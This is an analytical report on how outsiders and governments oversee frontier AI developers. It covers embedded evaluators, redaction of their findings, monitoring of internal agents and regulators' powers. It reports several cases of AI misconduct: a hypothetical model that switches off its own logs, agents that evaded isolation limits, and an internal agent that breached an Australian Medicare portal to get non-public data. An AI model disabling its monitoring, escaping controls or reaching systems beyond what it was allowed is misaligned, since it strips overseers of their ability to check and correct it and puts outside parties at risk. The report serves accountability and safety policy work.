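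Even if the evaluator finds the fault, Larkfield may have the right to redact the published report. It could remove the one-in-200 figure as commercially sensitive, and readers would learn only that the log sometimes failed. Publishing a report doesn't itself stop a release, so much depends on who reads the full version. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This arrangement may be the most valuable term in any of these agreements, because it gives the directors information that executives haven't edited.

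| Arrangement | Team and time | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from 2025 | One review per risk report | Claims in Anthropic's own reports | Unredacted reports, other internal material, answers from staff | Anthropic can withhold non-public facts; METR describes redactions that matter |
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Risk of rogue deployments | Most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, facts about use and monitoring | Companies could redact or anonymise facts, or leave silently; none could veto the report |
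| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 12 August to 29 October 2026 | How much AI speeds up research | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public facts; METR could say so |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October 2026 | Risk assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models would covertly work against OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
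| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI; Goodfire will publish some |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, raw reasoning, selected tests and past records | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

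Anthropic's October arrangement comes closest to employment. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the company gave six people from METR equipment, a place to work, and almost as much access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The redaction right is closer to a veto than it seems, because nobody else can check an evaluator's conclusion if the evidence for it is withheld.

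Transluce's agreement has a different weakness. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about any such model. The public report will therefore leave out the models that outsiders cannot test themselves, though the committee will see the results for them.

### When a member of staff tells an evaluator something

Embedded evaluators will get much of their information by talking to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators discover their blind spots through interviews (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

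Apollo is one assessor that can speak to OpenAI employees, under strict rules. It may not publish anything based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also keeps a list of employees who may speak to the assessors. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

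At Larkfield, an engineer on the list might mention over lunch that the model sometimes switches off its log. The evaluator could search the records for gaps and publish the fault if the records showed it. Without access to the records, the evaluator would have to ask Larkfield to confirm the remark, and if Larkfield refused, the report would mention the refusal. An engineer who isn't on the list would face a harder choice about whether to speak, because managers would know about the conversation before it took place. OpenAI's staff have particular reason to be careful, since by Korbak's account the company dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

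The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong, and an evaluator who published rumours would soon lose trust. Asking the company to confirm a statement also lets it correct misunderstandings. The list is harder to defend, because it restricts what evaluators hear as well as what they publish. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. However, an evaluator who has never heard of a problem would not know whom to ask for.

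### What the reviews have changed

METR's reviews have most clearly affected what developers write about themselves. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by its own staff, and test data for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's questions included whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

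An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. One disagreement remained on the record. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low.

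METR also reviewed each of Anthropic's redactions in that report and found them reasonable. It asked whether the public reason for each was sound, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against society's, and whether it affected any disagreement. Such a review lets readers put more trust in a document they can't see in full, and it places little burden on the developer.

The next major review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It drew on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after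 the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR published both its original review and a second one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company changed. METR thought even the corrected version did not adequately support its conclusion.

Weak support matters even when the conclusion is right, because executives act on these reports and the same reasoning could be wrong about the next model. METR had independent evidence to fall back on in this case, but it might have none for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

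Evaluators who read both the private and public versions of a report can learn something that neither version shows alone. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both wordings were defensible, but they would leave a legislator with different impressions.

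The factor of two mattered because Anthropic treats faster research as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after that date. By Gomez and colleagues' estimate of 110 days between major models, a new generation could arrive in that time. METR's warning came long after Anthropic had started using the models, though such a warning is most useful beforehand.

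Some findings have led to repairs. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes. Verifying them would take far less time than the original search.

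### The study that lost most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed researchers and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times, and they attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

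Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

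METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have been a good test of the company's priorities, since computing power used for one purpose isn't available for the other. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but an evaluator with a right to set its own questions could have insisted on finishing it, or at least explained what the refusal prevented it from learning.

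In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads its UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, had made a similar concession on X, while saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

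The argument for secrecy is stronger here than in most businesses. If the redacted pages explain how to train models faster, publishing them could speed up the race that METR was trying to measure. That justifies withholding the pages from competitors, but not from a small parliamentary committee that could read them in a secure room. It also leaves the developer to decide which redactions the reason covers. In the 2025 review, METR judged for itself whether the redactions were justified, but in November it reported Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

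Anthropic has since slowed some of its work. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes a summary of another EconoTimes report, which says Anthropic will not begin its next large pre-training run before January 2027. Staff will also have to wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research. It isn't publicly known whether METR's findings contributed to either decision. The waiting period could give an embedded evaluator two weeks to test a model before staff used it to help build the next one.

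### Access, claims and evidence

Access gives an evaluator the chance to look, but it doesn't settle what to look for. Apollo starts from what a developer would have to be able to say. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims about whether a model subverts the controls on itself or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
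- Demanding tests find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If it reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect this.

Evaluators then try to verify or falsify each claim and publish the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) compares this approach with auditing in other high-stakes industries. Fixing the claims in advance makes omissions harder to hide. If Apollo reports on three claims and says it could not assess internal use, readers know what is missing. An evaluator with a vague brief to "look at safety" might leave out internal use without anyone noticing.

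In September 2026, after the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, a paper on how to make sure that the results of this access are useful. A calculation for Larkfield shows why the distinction between access and evidence matters. If the model switches off its log in one of every 200 long sessions, an evaluator who examines n randomly chosen long sessions will miss the fault with probability 0.995ⁿ. That is about 61% for 100 sessions, and reducing it to 5% takes roughly 600.

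Even 600 sessions would be weak evidence if Larkfield had chosen them, or if the model had behaved well because it recognised the test. If the report said only "we had full access and found no problem", readers could not tell whether the evaluator had examined 100 sessions or 600. The evaluator has to publish how many sessions it examined, how it chose them and what would have counted as a failure.

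Apollo's third claim is especially hard to verify because it is a claim that something never happened. One example would refute it, but confirming it would take complete records of internal use and confidence that no agent had altered them. From a narrow selection of records, Apollo could conclude at most that it found no attempt in that selection. Apollo's approach therefore fits well with the point in Brookings' title, because evaluators can use the claims to decide which access is worth demanding and, when they are refused access, to identify which claim remains unproven.

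Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to verify anything. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can compare a company's accounts with rules that thousands of other auditors use, evaluators of AI systems have to invent much of their method, so outsiders need to see the evidence in order to criticise it. If Cotra is right, redactions weaken the individual report and also slow the research needed to develop proper standards.

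Her argument is a good reason to be wary of the words "audit" and "verified" in a developer's announcement. It does not rule out Apollo's design, since stating a claim precisely is one way to find out that nobody can yet test it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point when Anthropic let METR in, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

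### Are these evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He objects most strongly to Dario Amodei's claim, made in September, that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

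METR largely accepts that it depends on developers' goodwill, and wrote that its pilot with four developers "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

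METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it means that silence about any one company in the pilot is weak evidence. Companies' ability to leave silently weakened that evidence the most. In the argument that Sobel traces to Grossman and Milgrom, concealment backfires because the audience knows there is something to conceal. If a company can leave without anyone knowing it took part, the audience has no reason to be suspicious. A published list of refused requests, like the one Transluce promises, makes refusals visible, so companies again have something to lose by refusing.

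METR's terms with AI companies have improved over time. Some earlier agreements required METR to get companies' approval for its reports. The companies in the pilot could not block the public report, though they received a draft a week early as a courtesy. By November, METR could say openly that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. METR published this criticism while acknowledging that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions.

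Gyges also argues that METR's people are too close to those they assess. Some have strong social ties to developers' employees, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which Gyges considers inconsistent because tokens are worth money.

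Tokens are the least worrying of these connections, because METR uses them for its research and could do little else with them. Jobs may influence people more. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a role there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Movement between companies and evaluators is hard to avoid, since few people outside the developers know how to train the most capable models. Still, a rule that evaluators can't join a company for a year after assessing it would be a small burden and remove an obvious temptation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

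Evaluators' small size is harder to fix. METR has about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cites. In August, Anthropic was running about 5,000 AI agents for each of the six METR staff it later let in. Evaluators can sample records and use AI to search them, as METR did with much of its data, but they can't follow everything. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Using several evaluators also brings in different methods. At OpenAI, Goodfire looks inside models, Apollo looks for scheming and Transluce checks the company's own tests.

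For now, the shortage gives well-known evaluators some bargaining power. A developer that wants to name a respected evaluator in its announcement has few to choose from, and it would be awkward if they all refused. There is no clear sign that evaluators have used this power together. If METR, Apollo and Transluce agreed on minimum terms, such as disclosing when an evaluator withdraws and publishing a list of refused requests, a developer would find it harder to play them against each other. Transluce already plans to document its conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

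Developers raise a serious security objection, which is that each additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. If evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI, sensitive files need not leave the building. This addresses much of the concern about theft, but it also lets the developer see what the evaluators are reading, which may discourage employees from confiding in them.

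### Altman's pledge and the terms OpenAI signed

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models. He said Anthropic was committing to this without waiting for other developers. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Both companies' later announcements refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

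The arrangement OpenAI announced on 16 November was narrower. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had said from the start that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. Researchers at Nightingale think this may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

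OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. This approach has some merit, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a training run rewarded deception needs the run's data much more than employees' casual conversations, and Slack contains many private or irrelevant messages. A short pilot is also a sensible way to find out which permissions cause problems.

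But Altman did not promise a pilot, and the pilots lack the kind of access that would reveal unexpected problems. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet. An evaluator who could read that team's discussions might have asked the right question, while one confined to a single selected training run would probably never have heard of the problem. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but finds that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge.

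Anthropic came closer to its own pledge, though it faces a similar test over what METR may publish. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The November terms will look like a first step if the new ones let Transluce choose whom to interview, read ordinary internal discussions, and publish what it finds about models that OpenAI has not released.

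## What governments can demand, inspect and stop

METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A government can compel access if a law gives it that power and its officials know enough to use it. The weakest power a government can have is to receive reports a company writes about itself. Officials may also be able to demand particular documents, test a model, fine the company, or order it to change or withdraw the model.

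Stronger powers usually require officials to know more about a model. An official can receive a report while knowing nothing about the model, but needs to know roughly what is wrong with it before ordering a repair. The table shows governments' powers as of December 2026. "By agreement" means the developer can refuse.

| Law or body | Receive reports | Demand documents | Test models | Fine | Order changes | Halt or withdraw |
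|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | From the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In an investigation | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | In an investigation | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes | No | Mainly for breaking an earlier order | After a settlement or legal case | If a court agrees |
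| US and UK testing institutes | By agreement | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Once a developer knows that a model will pass that threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, so the Commission may hear of the model before training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

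The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

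The chapter requires developers to say who is responsible for risk at several levels. A supervisory body, such as the board, oversees the process, and named executives are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive monitors how well they do this and must not also run the research or product work that creates the risks, so Larkfield's head of product could not take this role. Internal audit could fill a further role, separate from these. But the code lets the company choose who fills these roles, and the chief executive could still make the final decision on a release.

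Developers that sign the code must also bring in independent outside evaluators, a requirement that stayed in despite talk of removing it during drafting, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions. One applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator, which is plausible while there are so few. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, judged partly by its scores on standard tests. Larkfield's new model might match its predecessor on every such test and still be the first to switch off its log. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, but OpenAI committed to more by signing the code.

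#### What the Commission can do with a suspect model

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It has three main powers, and the Commission can fine a company that resists any of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the office can request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must specify the information wanted, so the office has to know roughly what to look for. For example, it would uncover Larkfield's fault if it requested "records of gaps in agents' logs", but not if it requested only the company's safety policy.

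The office can also test a model when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can request access through the kind of interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests. These experts would have skills similar to those of METR's staff, but the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

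Finally, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but that clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and withdrawal has only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer facing withdrawal without an evaluation would probably fight it in court.

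A company that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, also allows fines for refusing access and for supplying incomplete or misleading information. A company can avoid a dispute by offering to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later but went ahead with those for general-purpose models. On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received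 extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. No one has publicly announced that the Commission has restricted a model.

The office may struggle to go much further. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about the size of METR, but the unit has to cover every major developer. Appointed experts could help, but they would come from the same small pool that developers and private evaluators recruit from.

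Developers don't need the office's approval to release a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, but it would have to learn of a problem early enough to ask. Under the code, a developer normally sends its full risk report when it puts the model on the market, or sometimes a few weeks later. Larkfield's report would arrive on the ninth day at the earliest.

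The power to withdraw a model is also limited to the EU. If the Commission removed Larkfield's model from sale in Europe, staff in California could keep using it to write code and train its successor. Losing European customers might persuade the company to repair the model everywhere, and for a big developer this could be the more important effect. But the threat of withdrawal is weak if no customers use the model.

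### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on large developers, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, governs its decisions and manages the risks of using models internally.

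Before or when a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and describes any outside evaluators' part in it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This is one of the few rules anywhere that require developers to inform a government about models no customer has seen. However, the act gives the office no power to send someone to check the company's summary.

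A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

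OpenAI may have owed California a report about the Hugging Face incident under the rule on deception, because its agents evaded limits meant to isolate them. The rule would have required someone to decide whether the agents' behaviour was deceptive and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot check the answer because the state keeps incident reports confidential, though it will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

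The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, so New York could not have used them in the incidents of 2026.

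The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose Larkfield has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, and a three-week delay would cost it $50 million. In Europe, it could be fined up to $600 million, so a chance of about one in twelve of paying that much would make the delay cheaper. In California, a single violation costs at most $1 million, so releasing the model without the delay would be cheaper even if Larkfield were certain to be caught. State penalties are better at deterring a company from neglecting paperwork, which costs little to do properly, than from taking a profitable risk. A public finding that Larkfield had broken a safety law might still hurt it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

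Some states now want outsiders to check what companies report, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three approaches. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers and sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. California passed two laws in 2026 to develop standards for auditors and create a state register, and only registered firms will be allowed to offer AI audits. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study licensing.

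A legal duty to have an audit would weaken one of the developer's strongest advantages over evaluators, the ability to end the arrangement. The developer would still have influence if it chose and paid the auditor. Requiring auditors to register may keep out incompetent firms, but it could also exclude a small research group with an unusual method, and nobody is sure yet which methods work.

### Federal investigators and government testers

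No federal law requires developers to publish a safety framework or submit a model for testing. A national policy framework from the White House (2026) was still a proposal in July. The federal government therefore relies mostly on older laws and companies' consent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the strongest existing powers to obtain information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Testimony under oath is harder for an executive to redact than an evaluator's report.

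The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If Larkfield told customers that its model kept complete logs, knowing it didn't, the agency would have a fairly ordinary deception case. The case would be harder if Larkfield had promised nothing and the main victim was a hospital that had never been a customer. The agency usually can't impose a fine for a first offence of this kind. More often it obtains an order that binds the company for years, with fines if the company breaks it. It can also ask a court to stop a practice at once. An investigation that began in the summer of 2026 examines things companies have already done and could take years to produce an order.

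The government's testers work faster but have no such powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. Britain's similar body, created in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is a research organisation within the department for science and technology, not a regulator. Both can use secret government knowledge about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which private evaluators mostly lack.

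Government testing has led companies to fix flaws in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since it did not want to sell a product that attackers could take over.

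Voluntary testing will probably find less when the tester's and the company's interests diverge. CAISI could not have forced OpenAI to let it examine the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in the spring of 2026, and it could have asked only if it knew about them. A developer that expects an unwelcome result can offer a later date or a narrower test. But compulsory testing could make staff more guarded, and an institute that had to test every model might test each one less thoroughly. A sensible law could keep the present cooperation and give testers the right to require a test when a company refuses.

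### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

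This is close to the three-lines model that banks use, with an outside check added. Because the committee hears directly from auditors, it doesn't depend entirely on the chief executive's account. But nothing in those four layers requires a company to send an auditor's findings to a government official.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no new regulatory requirements. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

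It has since become more specific. A White House task force for AI adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and agreed deadlines with the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
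| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its compliance |

A company could meet all of these commitments without learning anything about its models. The auditor has no deadline, and companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic have had most of these arrangements in some form for months, so the accord may change more at Meta, Nvidia and xAI. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors who would sit on the independent committee.

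A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, but existing laws could give its promises some force. If OpenAI wrote the external audit into its California framework, SB 53 would require it to carry out the audit. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force, which may make the companies reluctant to risk an FTC case.

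AI developers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, which can buy their products, change their export rules and support or oppose new laws. That influence was enough to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, even though officials had no formal authority over it. Informal pressure can work in days, but officials publish no reasons for it and the company has nothing to appeal against. It could also fall harder on a company that the president dislikes than on one with worse safeguards.

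### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It made the portal's server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

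The harm seems to have been slight. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither side found evidence of access to patients' records, and that much of the portal's material was already public. The agent did create a small test file on the server, according to OpenAI's later email. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been affected.

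Emails and messages released to the Australian parliament show why officials took so long to find out. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs |
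| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, and from 11 September the agency that runs the portal, but not the prime minister's office or the national cybersecurity and AI safety officials |

OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff at the agency, Services Australia, saw the email during a routine check almost 36 hours later, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. He was right, but his own government then took nine days to tell his office.

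#### Was anyone obliged to report it?

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It would have counted as a critical safety incident only if it had injured someone, brought about a catastrophic risk, or involved a model deceiving OpenAI in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely. None of that appears to have happened. Any report would have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to tell the Australian government. New York's law was not yet in force.

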